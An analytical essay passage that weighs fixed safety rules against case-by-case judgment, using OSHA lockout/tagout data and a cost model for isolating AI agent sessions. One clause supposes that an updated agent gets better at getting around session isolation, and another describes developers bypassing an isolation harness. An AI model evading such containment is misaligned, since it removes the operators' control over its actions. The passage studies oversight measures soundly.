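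Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, illustrates the difficulty using a US regulation that made airline pilots stop flying at 60. Everyone understands the regulation, but it grounds many pilots who are fit to fly and may let some unfit younger pilots keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds closer to the purpose, but people will interpret it in very different ways. Tables of age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might sort pilots more accurately, but would be laborious to apply.

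Exempting robust sixty-year-olds raises the same problem. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but it is a poor test of whether someone can fly a plane.

Some exceptions for agents are easier to define than fitness to fly. An operator can check whether a session has no credentials and no network route, and that condition is close to what makes a session harmless. The hospital case is more like OSHA's exemption for welding onto live pipelines, because someone still has to judge whether a shutdown is impractical. In a hospital, they would probably have to make that judgment in a hurry.

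### A cost model

We can use a simple model to compare a fixed rule that people sometimes skip with judgment that is sometimes wrong. A session counts as dangerous if it would cause a loss without isolation. All values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a session is dangerous | 1% |
| L | Loss from a dangerous session | 10,000 |
| c | Cost of isolating one session | 20 |
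| e | Effectiveness: share of losses that isolation prevents | 0.9 |
| a | Compliance rate under the fixed rule | varies |
| f | Share of all sessions that operators isolate under judgment | 0.1 |
| s | Share of dangerous sessions that operators isolate under judgment | 0.6 |
| j | Cost of judging one session | 1 |

The expected loss without any isolation, pL, is 100 per session. The two policies have these expected costs per session:

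Fixed rule: ac + (1 − ae)pL

Judgment: fc + j + (1 − se)pL

Under the fixed rule, operators isolate the share *a* of sessions where they comply, which prevents the share *ae* of the expected loss. Under case-by-case judgment, they isolate far fewer sessions but must assess every one, and they prevent only the share *se*.

Consider 1,000 sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. With full compliance, isolation costs 20,000. It fails in one of the 10 dangerous sessions on average, which costs another 10,000. The total is 30,000, or 30 per session.

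With judgment, operators spend 1,000 on assessments and 2,000 on isolating 100 sessions. They isolate six of the dangerous sessions and miss four. Isolation fails in an average of 0.6 of those six, so they can expect 4.6 losses, which cost 46,000. The total is 49,000, or 49 per session. The fixed rule is clearly cheaper, even though 990 of its 1,000 isolations were unnecessary.

If operators follow the rule only half the time, judgment costs less than the rule. Operators spend 10,000 on isolation, but five dangerous sessions run without it, and isolation fails in another 0.5 on average. The cost rises to 65 per session, which is still less than the 100 for doing nothing.

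Setting the two expressions equal gives the compliance rate at which the policies cost the same:

a = (sepL − fc − j) / (epL − c) = (54 − 2 − 1) / (90 − 20) = 51/70

A fixed rule saves more than case-by-case judgment if it is followed more than about 73 percent of the time. This threshold is what judgment saves compared with doing nothing, divided by what the rule saves when everyone follows it. Studies of how often factory workers actually lock out machines are therefore directly relevant to choosing between the two.

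The break-even compliance rate depends heavily on the expected loss. If the expected loss is ten times as high, at 1,000 per session, the rate falls to 61 percent. As the loss rises further, the rate approaches 60 percent, the value of *s*, because the costs of isolating and judging become small compared with the loss. For very dangerous work, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether people follow the rule more often than they recognize danger. If the expected loss is below about 47, judgment is cheaper than even a rule that everyone follows.

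Judgment is also better at the original stakes if operators isolate more than 81 percent of the dangerous sessions while still isolating only a tenth of all sessions. Normalization of deviance favors a fixed rule. If a long run of quiet sessions halves *s* to 0.3, the loss under judgment is 76, and a fixed rule is better even with only 50 percent compliance.

The same numbers determine how certain an operator should be before claiming a broken leg. Skipping isolation saves 20. If the session turns out to be dangerous, skipping it costs 9,000 on average, which is 90 percent of the loss. The waiver is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than one in 450 such sessions is dangerous. Sessions on a computer with no network and no credentials could meet that test. An operator's feeling that the task looks routine is probably not reliable enough to justify a waiver, and few operators have seen enough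 dangerous sessions to know how reliable it is.

The formulas leave out the cost of writing and testing the rule, so whether the rule is worthwhile also depends on how often it is used, as in Kaplow's analysis. With full compliance, the rule saves 19 per session compared with judgment, so a procedure that costs 9,500 to develop breaks even after 500 sessions.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, isolation has a small, constant cost, but in practice it can also stop an agent from doing its job. If isolation makes one session in ten fail, and each failure wastes work worth 250, the average cost of isolating rises from 20 to 45. A perfectly followed rule then costs 55 per session, compared with 51.5 for case-by-case judgment. The case for a fixed rule therefore depends on finding an isolation procedure that leaves most tasks possible.

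Operators will also probably comply less often in dangerous sessions than in harmless ones. An engineer trying to end an outage at night has reason to skip steps to save time and to give the agent broad access, which makes the session more dangerous. If operators comply in 90 percent of all sessions but only half of the dangerous ones, the rule costs 73 per session, far more than judgment does. An audit that reported 90 percent compliance would make this policy look successful. At that overall rate, the rule beats judgment only if operators comply in more than about 77 percent of dangerous sessions.

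Average costs can also hide errors that many sessions share. If isolation is 90 percent effective, it might fail independently in one dangerous session out of ten, or there might be a one-in-ten chance that the standard procedure misses a network route and protects no session at all. Ten dangerous sessions produce one expected loss either way, but a shared flaw gives the company a one-in-ten chance of suffering all ten losses, which it might not survive. Varied human judgments are less likely to fail all at once, but they are much harder to repair. With a standard procedure, a single well-designed isolation check could find the flaw, and one repair would then fix it everywhere.

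However, operators' judgments about agents may not vary much. If a thousand sessions use the same model and its developer updates it, the danger can change in all of them at once, while every operator still relies on experience with the old version. A fixed procedure does not depend on that experience, although the update could also make the agent better at getting around the isolation.

Software changes the comparison between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment most. A person has to fit a padlock, but a harness can block a session from starting until the isolation check has passed. Compliance within that harness can then approach 100 percent, and each isolation may take only a few seconds of computing. Software can also make case-by-case judgment quicker, for example by scoring each session's risk automatically, but any error in the scoring then affects everyone who relies on it.

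A developer who finds the harness slow may also bypass it by starting the agent from a personal laptop, so compliance should be measured as the share of all sessions that go through the harness. If that share is 70 percent, and the sessions outside the harness are no more dangerous than the rest, the fixed rule costs 51 per session and judgment costs 49. The sessions outside may well be more dangerous, since developers have the most reason to avoid the harness when a task needs access that it would block.

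## Deaths before and after the lockout rule

Whether a fixed rule works better than judgment depends heavily on how often people follow it. In *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*, Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007) compared death rates before and after the lockout rule took effect and found no evidence that it had reduced them. This result concerns the legal requirement and does not show that lockout fails to protect workers who use it.

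### The forecast of 122 deaths

Safety materials often state that compliance with the rule prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. The death figure comes from a forecast that OSHA published with the rule in 1989, before anyone had to comply with it.

OSHA's consultants, Eastern Research Group, estimated that poor or missing lockout caused 7.1 percent of deaths and 2 percent of injuries in the industries the rule would cover. For 1984, that came to 144 deaths, 33,432 injuries that caused at least one lost workday, and 37,561 less serious injuries. OSHA assumed that every employer and worker would comply fully, and that this would prevent 85 percent of these accidents. The other 15 percent were accidents that could happen despite full compliance, such as a block giving way under a suspended machine part.

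0.85 × 144 ≈ 122 deaths prevented per year

By the same calculation, the rule would prevent 28,416 serious and 31,926 lesser injuries, or about 60,300 in all. The familiar figure of 120 deaths is therefore 122 rounded down. The figure of 50,000 injuries is harder to trace because it matches neither injury estimate nor their sum. OSHA's *Notice of Public Meeting on Review of the Control of Hazardous Energy* (1997), published seven years after the rule took effect, repeats the original numbers and presents them as estimates from 1989.

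The forecast depends heavily on the 7.1 percent figure. OSHA acknowledged that employers failed to report some accidents and that official records often put lockout failures under other headings, such as "caught in", so the true share may have been higher. The UAW estimated that lockout failures caused 26 percent of work deaths among its members. If that share held in every covered industry, the forecast would rise to about 450 deaths a year. That share probably did not hold everywhere, because car workers spend more time around heavy machinery than most people.

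Full compliance is the more doubtful assumption. Only some employers locked out their machines properly in 1989. If the rule closed half the gap between existing practice and full compliance, the forecast would fall to 61 prevented deaths a year.

A federal appeals court later told OSHA to justify the rule more fully. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993) again relied on a prediction that preferring locks to tags would save more lives.

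### OSHA's review in 2000

OSHA began looking at the lockout rule's actual results in 1997, when it opened a formal review. OSHA uses such reviews to decide whether to keep, change or rescind a standard, based on available data and comments from the people affected, according to its *Lookback Reviews*. In June 2000, it concluded that the rule should stay unchanged. Most commenters, including unions, large companies and trade associations, agreed. OSHA also cited three sets of data as proof that the rule worked.

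The United Auto Workers union reported that lockout-related deaths among its members fell by 20 percent a year between 1989 and 1997, or by 30 percent a year after adjusting for a rise in the proportion of car workers exposed to the hazard. Another union, the United Steelworkers, reported that such deaths fell by 55 percent at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997.

OSHA summarized these results as a reduction of "20% to 55%", but the first figure is a yearly rate and the second is a total. Among car workers, the fall of 20 percent a year lasted eight years and came to 83 percent in total. In steel, the fall of 55 percent took seven years, which is about 11 percent a year. The decline was therefore much steeper among car workers, although OSHA's summary makes it look smaller.

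It also involved very few deaths. The UAW had counted 72 lockout deaths among its members from 1973 to 1988, an average of 4.5 a year. An 83 percent fall from that level would leave fewer than one a year. With numbers this small, two or three more or fewer accidents can change the trend considerably.

Bulzacchelli and colleagues criticized both union analyses. The UAW's covered only deaths after the rule was issued, so it could not show whether the decline had started earlier or whether the rule had made it steeper. The Steelworkers' analysis gave lockout deaths only as a proportion of all deaths, which can fall even when the number of lockout deaths does not. If 10 of 40 deaths result from lockout failures in one period and 10 of 60 in the next, the share drops from 25 to 17 percent.

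The third set of data came from a study of wood-processing plants in Maine. Researchers interviewed 157 workers who had reported injuries and 251 who had not, and asked whether they knew of a lockout program in their plant. OSHA reported that injured workers were "three times less likely" than uninjured workers to work somewhere with such a program.

That is a misreading. *Work environment risk factors for injuries in wood processing* (Holcroft and Punnett, 2009) reported that 75 percent of the injured workers and 92 percent of the uninjured workers knew of a program. Injured workers were therefore about three times as likely to know of no program, 25 percent against 8 percent. OSHA's phrase probably comes from the odds ratio of 0.3 in an earlier report on the same study, *Case-Control Study of Sawmill Injuries in Maine* (Punnett, 1994). An odds ratio here divides the injured workers' odds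 of knowing of a program by the uninjured workers' odds. The 2009 percentages give odds of 3 (75 to 25) and 11.5 (92 to 8), and so a ratio of roughly 0.3.

The difference shrank when Holcroft and Punnett accounted for physical workload, training, sex and other factors. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.2. The result was no longer statistically significant because that interval includes 1, which would mean no association.

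About half of the injuries were strains and other overexertions, which lockout cannot prevent. Lockout should matter most for sudden injuries, such as a hand caught in a machine, but it was not among the predictors in the final model for those injuries. In plants that made smaller wood products, the adjusted odds ratio for all injuries was 0.05, which would mean that a lockout program cut the odds of injury by 95 percent. Lockout can hardly have done that alone, since plants with lockout programs probably also have better training and more attentive managers.

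The choice of workers may also have exaggerated the difference. Among people selected for the uninjured group, those who took part came from much safer workplaces than those who did not, with 269 injuries per 1,000 workers a year compared with 593. Safer workplaces are more likely to have lockout programs. The researchers collected their data between 1991 and 1994, when every plant was already subject to the federal rule. The study can suggest that plants with programs are safer, but it can't measure the rule's effect because it has no data from before the rule.

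### Twenty-two years of death rates

Bulzacchelli and colleagues used an *interrupted time series*, a method of tracking an outcome before and after a change to check for a break in the trend. Their data covered 1980 to 2001, ten years before the rule took effect and twelve after.

Death certificates have no code for lockout failures, so the researchers counted all 3,323 deaths involving machinery in manufacturing over the 22 years. An older OSHA study suggested that failures to control hazardous energy caused 43 to 76 percent of such deaths. The researchers chose manufacturing because 74 to 82 percent of lockout accidents happen there. They left out nonfatal injuries because lockout failures account for only about 2 percent of them, which would make any effect harder to see.

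A falling death rate could have many causes, so the researchers also tracked deaths that the rule should not have affected: manufacturing deaths that did not involve machinery, such as falls, and machinery deaths in construction, which the rule excludes. Before 1990, machinery death rates in construction had moved roughly in step with those in manufacturing, while rates in mining, another excluded industry, had not.

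| Deaths | Average yearly change in rate, 1980–1989 | Average yearly change in rate, 1990–2001 | Adjusted change after the rule, deaths per 100,000 workers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, manufacturing | +0.15% | −4.59% | +0.05 (−0.14 to 0.25) |
| Other causes, manufacturing | −2.93% | −2.71% | +0.18 (−0.18 to 0.53) |
| Machinery, construction | −1.08% | −4.53% | −0.72 (−1.65 to 0.21) |

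Something other than the lockout rule was evidently making work around machinery safer in the 1990s. The rate of machinery deaths in manufacturing was flat for a decade and then fell by 4.59 percent a year, but it fell almost as fast, by 4.53 percent a year, in construction, where employers had no duty to follow the rule.

The crude figures are still consistent with the rule having some effect. Construction deaths were already falling slowly in the 1980s, so the improvement after 1990 was somewhat larger in manufacturing. Manufacturing deaths from other causes fell at about the same pace throughout, so the change in 1990 was specific to machinery. Lockout may also have spread to construction through contractors who worked in both industries, which would make construction a poor comparison.

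To go beyond the crude rates, the researchers fitted a regression model for each group:

death rate = constant + *b* × (0 before 1990, 1 from 1990) + steady time trend + workforce and economic factors

The model accounted for the proportion of young men in the workforce, economic output, workers' education and, for manufacturing, overtime. The number *b* is the change in the death rate that remains after the model has accounted for everything else, so it should be clearly negative if the rule saved lives. For machinery deaths in manufacturing, *b* was +0.05 per 100,000 full-time production workers, or about seven more deaths a year. The interval includes zero, so the estimate is indistinguishable from no effect, and the rule almost certainly did not cause seven extra deaths a year.

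Other versions of the model produced similar estimates. The researchers let the effect build up over one or four years and begin in 1988 or 1989, in case employers had prepared early. They added the death rates of the two comparison groups to the model, which moved the estimate to +0.02. They also dropped the years 1999 to 2001, when a new system for coding causes of death might have distorted the counts, and got −0.04. None of these estimates was statistically significant.

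### What the study could have missed

The researchers estimated seven numbers from 22 yearly death rates, and several factors in their model rose or fell together. The variable for the rule, which switches from 0 to 1 in 1990, has a correlation of 0.86 with a steady time trend over those years, so the estimated trend could include some of the rule's effect. This is less of a worry because the researchers got much the same result when they left the trend out.

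They also calculated the study's *statistical power*, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. Manufacturing had averaged 175 machinery deaths a year before the rule. If lockout failures caused 43 to 76 percent of those deaths and the rule prevented 85 percent of them, as OSHA expected, deaths should have fallen by 64 to 113 a year. The researchers put their chance of detecting a drop of that size at 50 to 80 percent.

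The confidence interval suggests that the test was more sensitive than the power calculation implies. A rate of 0.05 per 100,000 corresponds to about seven deaths a year, so the interval runs from roughly 20 fewer deaths a year to 35 more. If the model is right, a reduction of 64 is well outside that range. The power calculation is rougher because the researchers had to guess how much of the variation in death rates an effect of that size would explain. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence against the full benefit OSHA forecast, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A benefit of 10 or 15 factory workers saved a year could easily have gone undetected.

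Counting all machinery deaths together could also hide a change in lockout deaths. If lockout deaths fell by 15 a year while other machinery deaths rose by 15, the total would not change. Bulzacchelli and colleagues found no evidence in earlier research that other machinery deaths had changed substantially, but they could not separate the two types in their own data.

One of their two explanations for the missing effect is that many employers adopted lockout before the law required it. Voluntary guidelines had existed since the early 1970s, and OSHA spent a decade preparing the rule in public. Early adoption would have moved some of the benefit into the 1980s. But machinery death rates in manufacturing did not fall in the 1980s, so either early adoption saved few lives or something else was making factories more dangerous at the same time.

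The other explanation, that many employers ignored the rule after 1990, is more convincing. Lockout was among the standards OSHA's inspectors cited most often in the 1990s, and it was still among the top five in every branch of manufacturing when the study appeared. Citations do not measure the compliance rate, but they show that OSHA was wrong to assume full compliance.

### Lockout and the law that requires it

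A law can save lives through lockout only if it leads employers to set up programs, those programs lead workers to use their locks, and the locks keep machines from moving. The time series tests all three steps together. If workers don't use their locks, death rates will stay the same however good the locks are.

The evidence that lockout itself works is mostly physical, since a machine with no energy left in it cannot move. *Circumstances of fatal lockout/tagout-related injuries in manufacturing* (2008) also analyzed OSHA accident reports from 1984 to 1997 and concluded that lockout could have prevented many of the deaths.

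The statistical evidence is thinner. Bulzacchelli and colleagues wrote that lockout is effective in reducing injuries, but their source was OSHA's 2000 review, which included small union counts and a misread Maine study. Comparing workers who lock out with those who don't also probably overstates the benefit, because careful workers in well-run plants are more likely to lock out and would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

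Some arithmetic shows how a good procedure and a disappointing law can go together:

deaths prevented by the law = deaths that full compliance would prevent × share of the compliance gap that the law closes

In manufacturing, the first number on the right is 64 to 113 a year. At the most favorable end of the confidence interval, the law prevented about 20 deaths, so it closed at most 18 to 31 percent of the gap, even if lockout works exactly as well as OSHA assumed. This bound is rough because it depends on every unlocked job being equally dangerous. If the law mainly changed behavior in plants that were already fairly safe, it could have closed more of the gap and still saved few lives.

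A company that ordered its staff to isolate every AI agent session could get the same result. If its careful teams already isolate their sessions and its hurried teams ignore the order, its losses will hardly change, even if isolation works perfectly wherever people use it. The company would need to know how many sessions became isolated because of the order.

Later research on lockout has often been narrower. For example, *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin et al., 2016) covers an effort to improve machine safety in small businesses, and notes that lockout was still among the standards OSHA cited most often in manufacturing. A better test of the law itself would compare deaths that investigators had individually classified as lockout failures across places that introduced the requirement in different years. Studies of inspections could help show what enforcement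 adds, but they would be less informative about plants that inspectors do not visit.

Bulzacchelli and colleagues recommended stronger enforcement and incentives for employers to do more than the legal minimum. They also proposed finding out when workers tend to skip lockout, so employers could focus on those situations or redesign the work to avoid them.

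## Accident files and workplace compliance

Nobody keeps a national record of ordinary machine repairs, so it is hard to know how often workers lock out machines. Fatal repairs are much better documented because investigators write up most of the deaths. Their reports show how lockout fails but contain little about how often workers use it successfully.

### How 624 workers died

*Circumstances of fatal lockout/tagout-related injuries in manufacturing* covers accidents from 1984 to 1997. The researchers, most of whom also worked on the study of death rates, searched OSHA's accident summaries for the keyword "lockout". They found 592 fatal accidents, which killed 624 people. Twenty-five of them died in a food plant fire that started because nobody had cut the energy to a cooker.

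The researchers read the summaries in random order without knowing the dates. They recorded the job, the machine, the injury and whether anyone had tried to control the energy. A second reader classified a tenth of the cases and agreed with the first about energy control in 80 percent of them.

Machine parts caught or crushed 325 of the victims, electricity killed 165, and machinery, parts or tools struck another 67. Repairs accounted for 107 accidents, cleaning for 100 and clearing jams for 66. The most common scenarios were cleaning a mixer or blender (26 accidents), cleaning a conveyor (23), and installing or dismantling electrical equipment (18). These three scenarios made up only 11 percent of the total, so a campaign aimed at a few machines would miss most of the deaths.

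| Energy control | Accidents | Share of all 592 | Share of the 441 clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely no lockout attempt | 348 | 58.8% | 78.9% |
| Probably no lockout attempt | 55 | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Lockout attempt failed through human error | 31 | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Mechanical failure despite energy control | 7 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% | n/a |

Nobody had attempted lockout in about 91 percent of the clear cases. The true share across all cases could be anywhere from 68 to 94 percent, depending on what happened in the 151 unclear ones.

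The researchers did not separately count lockouts that another person defeated, for instance by removing a lock. They put an accident in the "probably no attempt" group if someone had started the machine by mistake, or deliberately but without knowing that anyone was near it. But similar accidents appear in the "definitely no attempt" group. In one, a man was cleaning a mixer when a supervisor started it from a remote control panel. The supervisor could not see him and assumed that a switch on the mixer was open.

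### The NIOSH investigations

NIOSH investigates far fewer deaths than OSHA, but in more detail. NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release*, the 1999 alert, reviewed 1,281 fatal accidents from 1982 to 1997. In 152 of them, people were installing, maintaining, servicing or repairing machines or similar equipment. NIOSH divided these 152 by the step that had gone wrong:

- In 124 cases (82 percent), someone had failed to completely cut off, block or release the energy.
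- In 17 cases (11 percent), they had cut off the energy but had not locked and tagged the switch or valve.
- In 11 cases (7 percent), they had not tested that the energy was off.

NIOSH's *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death* (2011) extends the series to 2006 and reports 185 deaths, attributing 142 to incomplete isolation and 31 to a missing lock and tag. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 33 deaths from 1998 to 2006, of which 18 involved incomplete isolation and 14 a missing lock and tag. Missing locks and tags rose from 11 percent of the earlier cases to 42 percent of the later ones. This might mean that more workers were switching machines off but still not locking them. However, 33 cases is a very small sample, and the mix of deaths that states referred to NIOSH could also have changed.

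The 2011 publication also misquotes the study of OSHA summaries. It gives 348 as the total number of cases, with no attempt at lockout in more than half of them. The study covered 592 accidents, and in 348 of those nobody attempted lockout. A reader who relied on NIOSH's version could conclude that there were as few as 175 such accidents.

NIOSH's *Conducting a Periodic Inspection for Each Procedure* (2021) reports more than 160 lockout-related injuries and deaths from 2018 to 2020. This figure comes from OSHA's database and includes people who survived, so it does not continue the series.

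The 1999 alert also reports that the United Auto Workers attributed 83 of 414 deaths (20 percent) among its members from 1973 to 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures. The 83 presumably include the 72 deaths that the union had already counted up to 1988. The 152 maintenance deaths make up 12 percent of NIOSH's total. Parker and colleagues give a lower figure of 9 percent for manufacturing deaths in OSHA's files from 2003 to 2013. The percentages differ partly because they cover different groups, and NIOSH's total includes deaths in many kinds of work besides car making.

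### A debarker in South Carolina

One of the later NIOSH cases shows that someone can use locks and still leave a machine dangerous. *Millwright Killed When Pinned Between the Feed Rolls of a Debarker* (2007) describes the death of a 52-year-old maintenance worker at a lumber mill in January 2006. The mill's debarker stripped bark from logs with large toothed rolls, which compressed air moved up and down. His job was to weld new metal onto the worn teeth, a repair he had never done before.

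To make the machine safe, the worker had to lock six electrical disconnects, close and lock an air valve, and release the air left in the lines. He locked only two of the disconnects, leaving the other four on and the air valve open. After welding for about ten minutes, he put his head between the upper and lower rolls to reach more of the teeth. The air system cycled automatically, and the rolls closed on his head.

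He missed the isolation step by never cutting off the air supply. Closing the valve alone would not have been enough, since air trapped in the lines could still have moved the rolls. A test before he started should have revealed the problem, but only if he had tested the air pressure as well as the electricity.

According to the company's written procedure, the air valve was at the lower right of the debarker. To reach it from the front of the machine, the worker would have had to climb some steps, walk 20 feet along a metal catwalk and go down steep steps at the back. He could not see the valve from where he was working. The procedure had no instructions for releasing the trapped air or checking that it was gone. Its instructions for the electrical supply were to switch off the breakers, with no mention of locks, so his two locks went beyond the written instructions.

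The mill had a full-time safety manager, a written safety program and monthly safety meetings, one of which he had attended that day. Signs on the machine told workers to lock it out and warned that it could start at any time. An auditor who only checked for a program, training and locks would have found all three.

This case also shows why NIOSH's percentages are not directly comparable with those from the OSHA summaries. NIOSH counts it as a failure to completely de-energize the machine, along with cases in which nobody switched anything off. The classification used for the OSHA summaries would probably count it as a lockout attempt that failed through human error, so NIOSH's 82 percent is not the share of victims who ignored lockout.

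### When someone else restores the power

In three of the five deaths that NIOSH described in its 1999 alert, a coworker or another company's staff restored the power or started the machine. NIOSH chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such accidents are. In two of them, workers had taken a partial precaution, but it did not prevent the death.

A 53-year-old electrical worker was wiping down equipment at a power plant. Someone had switched off the circuit breaker and tagged it without locking it, which the plant's procedures allowed. Plant staff then restored the power despite the tag, without his or his coworkers' knowledge, and he touched two live terminals.

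At a concrete pipe factory, a 25-year-old man cleaned a mixer at the end of each shift. Investigators concluded that the mixer's operator had switched off the main breaker and then gone to make a phone call. The cleaner flipped the breaker back on, thinking he was turning it off, and climbed in without pressing the switch that would have shown whether the mixer had power. The operator came back and pressed that switch to make sure the mixer was off. The mixer started, and the cleaner died of his injuries. A lock on the breaker would have prevented the cleaner from turning it on, and pressing the switch before he climbed in would have protected him.

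### What accident files leave out

Accident files leave out jobs that went well, so they cannot show how dangerous a repair is with or without lockout. The study of OSHA summaries found 38 deaths after an attempted lockout and 403 where lockout was definitely or probably not attempted. The researchers took this as a sign that lockout works when people use it properly. That is likely, but the counts alone do not prove it, because deaths after an attempted lockout would also be few if workers rarely attempted it.

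The comparison depends on *a*, the share of jobs on which workers attempted lockout:

relative danger without lockout = (403 / (1 − *a*)) / (38 / *a*)

The accident files don't show how often workers attempted lockout, so we can't tell from them how much deadlier jobs were without it. If workers attempted lockout on half of all jobs, the jobs where they skipped it were about 11 times as deadly as the rest. If they attempted it on 90 percent, the ratio was about 95, and if they attempted it on only 9 percent, the two groups were about equally deadly. Even if we knew that share, the comparison would be fair only if the two groups of jobs were otherwise equally dangerous.

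Searching for the keyword "lockout" may also have distorted the figures. Investigators probably used that keyword more often when a missing lock was the obvious cause, and they may have filed accidents in which someone had applied a lock incorrectly under other headings.

The files are more useful for comparing the periods before and after lockout became a legal duty. Nobody attempted lockout in 59.6 percent of the fatal accidents before January 1990 and in 57.2 percent of those afterward. A large rise in compliance should have lowered this share more. Suppose that attempts rose from half of all jobs to three-quarters, while the danger of each kind of job stayed the same. Among clear cases, the share without an attempt would then fall from 91 percent to about 78 percent. The nearly unchanged share is therefore modest evidence that the rule did not greatly increase lockout on the most dangerous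 jobs, which would help explain why the national death trend showed no clear benefit.

A company that runs AI agents can avoid this gap in the evidence if its harness records every session, including those where nothing went wrong.

### Lockout in small metal shops

Parker and colleagues wrote that there were no data on how far manufacturers had put lockout programs in place. Their study, part of the National Machine Guarding Program, helped fill this gap for small metal-fabrication firms in the United States. Safety consultants from two insurance companies visited 221 firms with 3 to 150 employees. At each firm, they checked the lockout paperwork and examined 12 randomly chosen machines.

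The consultants then gave the owner a report, helped draw up a plan for the year, and followed up after three and six months. They supplied sample procedures and encouraged firms to set up a safety committee of managers and workers. After 12 months, they repeated the checks at the 160 firms that completed the program. Most of the firms that dropped out had changed insurers.

| Measure | At the start | After 12 months |
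|---|---|---|
| Lockable disconnects, average score | 88% | 92% |
| Lockout procedures, average score | 8% | 33% |
| Lockout program, average score | 55% | 76% |
| Firms with a written lockout program | 68% | 86% |
| Firms with lockout training records for all employees | 48% | 73% |
| Firms with records of annual audits | 24% | 54% |

Most machines could already be fitted with a lock, but hardly any had lockout instructions posted nearby. The procedures score rose by 25 points, but of the 115 firms that started at zero, 63 were still at zero a year later, despite the visits and free templates.

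The procedures score was low partly because the consultants counted only procedures posted on or near the machine. OSHA does not require posting, and a firm that kept good instructions in an office binder would have scored zero. Instructions in a binder may not help much, though, because the consultants often met employees who could not find the procedure for a particular machine when asked.

Firms that set up a safety committee during the study raised their procedures score by 44 points, compared with 14 points for firms that never had one. Committees may well help, but an owner who agrees to start one is probably also more willing to write procedures. The study had no control group because the researchers thought it unethical to find serious hazards and withhold advice about them. Some firms might have improved without the program.

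The main limitation is that the consultants did not watch anyone lock out a machine, because small shops do repairs at irregular times and the consultants could not wait for one. The study shows whether workers had the equipment and instructions they needed, but not how often they used them. Compliance could have been above or below the roughly 73 percent at which a fixed rule became cheaper than judgment in the cost model.

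### What researchers saw in Quebec

In *Observation and analysis of 57 lockout procedures applied to machinery*, Quebec researchers Poisson and Chinniah (2015) watched people lock out machines at eight sawmills. They found that workers left out important steps and did some jobs with no lockout at all.

Karimi (2019) reports in *Understanding the Control of Hazardous Energies on Machinery* that the sawmill workers did not test that the energy was off and restarted machines without warning colleagues who might be in danger. Many workers, especially experienced ones, did not read the placards that listed each machine's lockout steps. They were most likely to skip the placard when they had only one or two energy sources to isolate. Skipping the placard saves a little time but can be dangerous if someone has modified the machine since the worker last repaired it.

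Karimi also studied 14 organizations from several Quebec industries, using group interviews, documents and site visits. Their lockout programs were incomplete, but the workers' practice was better than the documents suggested. At the South Carolina mill, a safety program that looked well organized had a serious gap. An audit of the paperwork can therefore make a workplace look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

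Accident reports from Quebec show that workers do not always use lockout, even at companies that have a lockout program. According to Karimi, Chinniah analyzed 106 accidents involving moving machine parts and found 54 in which workers had not used lockout during maintenance, repairs or unjamming. Twenty-one of those happened at companies that had a lockout program.

The Quebec visits are better evidence of workers' behavior than records are, but they do not give a reliable compliance rate. The samples were small, and workers may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

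### Why citations do not measure compliance

The lockout rule was OSHA's third most cited standard in fiscal year 2026, with 1,863 recorded violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026). The count is preliminary. EHS Today's *Top 10 OSHA Violations of 2026* (2026) notes that it covers October 2025 to August 2026 and leaves out states that run their own safety agencies.

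Safety+Health's *OSHA's Top 10* gives a preliminary count of 2,177 for fiscal 2025. The preliminary count for the following year was 1,863, a drop of 14 percent. The final count for fiscal 2025 was 2,562, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*. The drop from that figure to 1,863 is 27 percent, but this compares a complete count with an incomplete one.

Even that smaller drop does not show that more workers were using locks. In 2026, citations fell for each of the ten most cited standards, possibly because inspectors visited fewer workplaces or cited fewer of the problems they found. Lockout moved up from fourth place to third even though its count fell, because citations for ladders fell faster.

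The counts are also a poor guide to whether a worker used a lock on a particular job. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) analyzed 4,771 violations from fiscal 2025, including those found by state agencies. Hardly any concerned a missing lock. Procedures accounted for 1,491 of the violations, training for 1,000 and periodic inspections for 920, together 71.5 percent of the total.

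The article is only partly right to treat these three groups as paperwork problems. The rule requires employers to use their procedures as well as write them, so some of the 1,491 violations may involve machines that nobody locked out. Inspectors also find missing paperwork more easily than missing locks, because they can ask for a training record on any day but can catch a mechanic working without a lock only during a repair.

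OSHA has no count of all the jobs that required lockout, so its data can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The number of such jobs could be huge. West Fraser (2025), a wood-products company, estimates that its staff alone perform almost 2 million lockouts a year. It points out that even if they did 99 percent correctly, 20,000 would still be wrong. That hypothetical figure is more than ten times the number of violations in OSHA's latest national count.

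The annual inspections that OSHA requires also do not show how often workers follow every lockout step, because the employer's certificate does not have to record whether the worker did so.

### Why workers skip lockout and what helps

What is known about why workers skip lockout comes more from investigators and safety specialists than from workers. In the survey behind the 1989 rule, injured workers often mentioned lost time. Large equipment can take a long time to lock out. MRO Magazine reports that one paper mill's lockout team spent about 24 hours preparing and carrying out the lockout for a single shutdown, roughly 40 percent longer than before. A short cleaning job on a small machine may require locking out only one switch, but even a few minutes can seem excessive when the job takes less.

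Unclear instructions also cause lockout problems, even for people who intend to comply. Workplace Safety North's *Top 10 root causes of deficient lockout* ranks the causes that experts identified in Ontario's pulp and paper industry. Poorly identified equipment came second, missing written procedures third and inaccurate lockout sheets fourth, ahead of shortcuts in fifth place and fatigue and workload in sixth. A history of working without lockout came ninth. The ranking reflects the experts' opinions, not a count of accidents, but it suggests that much of the problem isn't due to careless workers.

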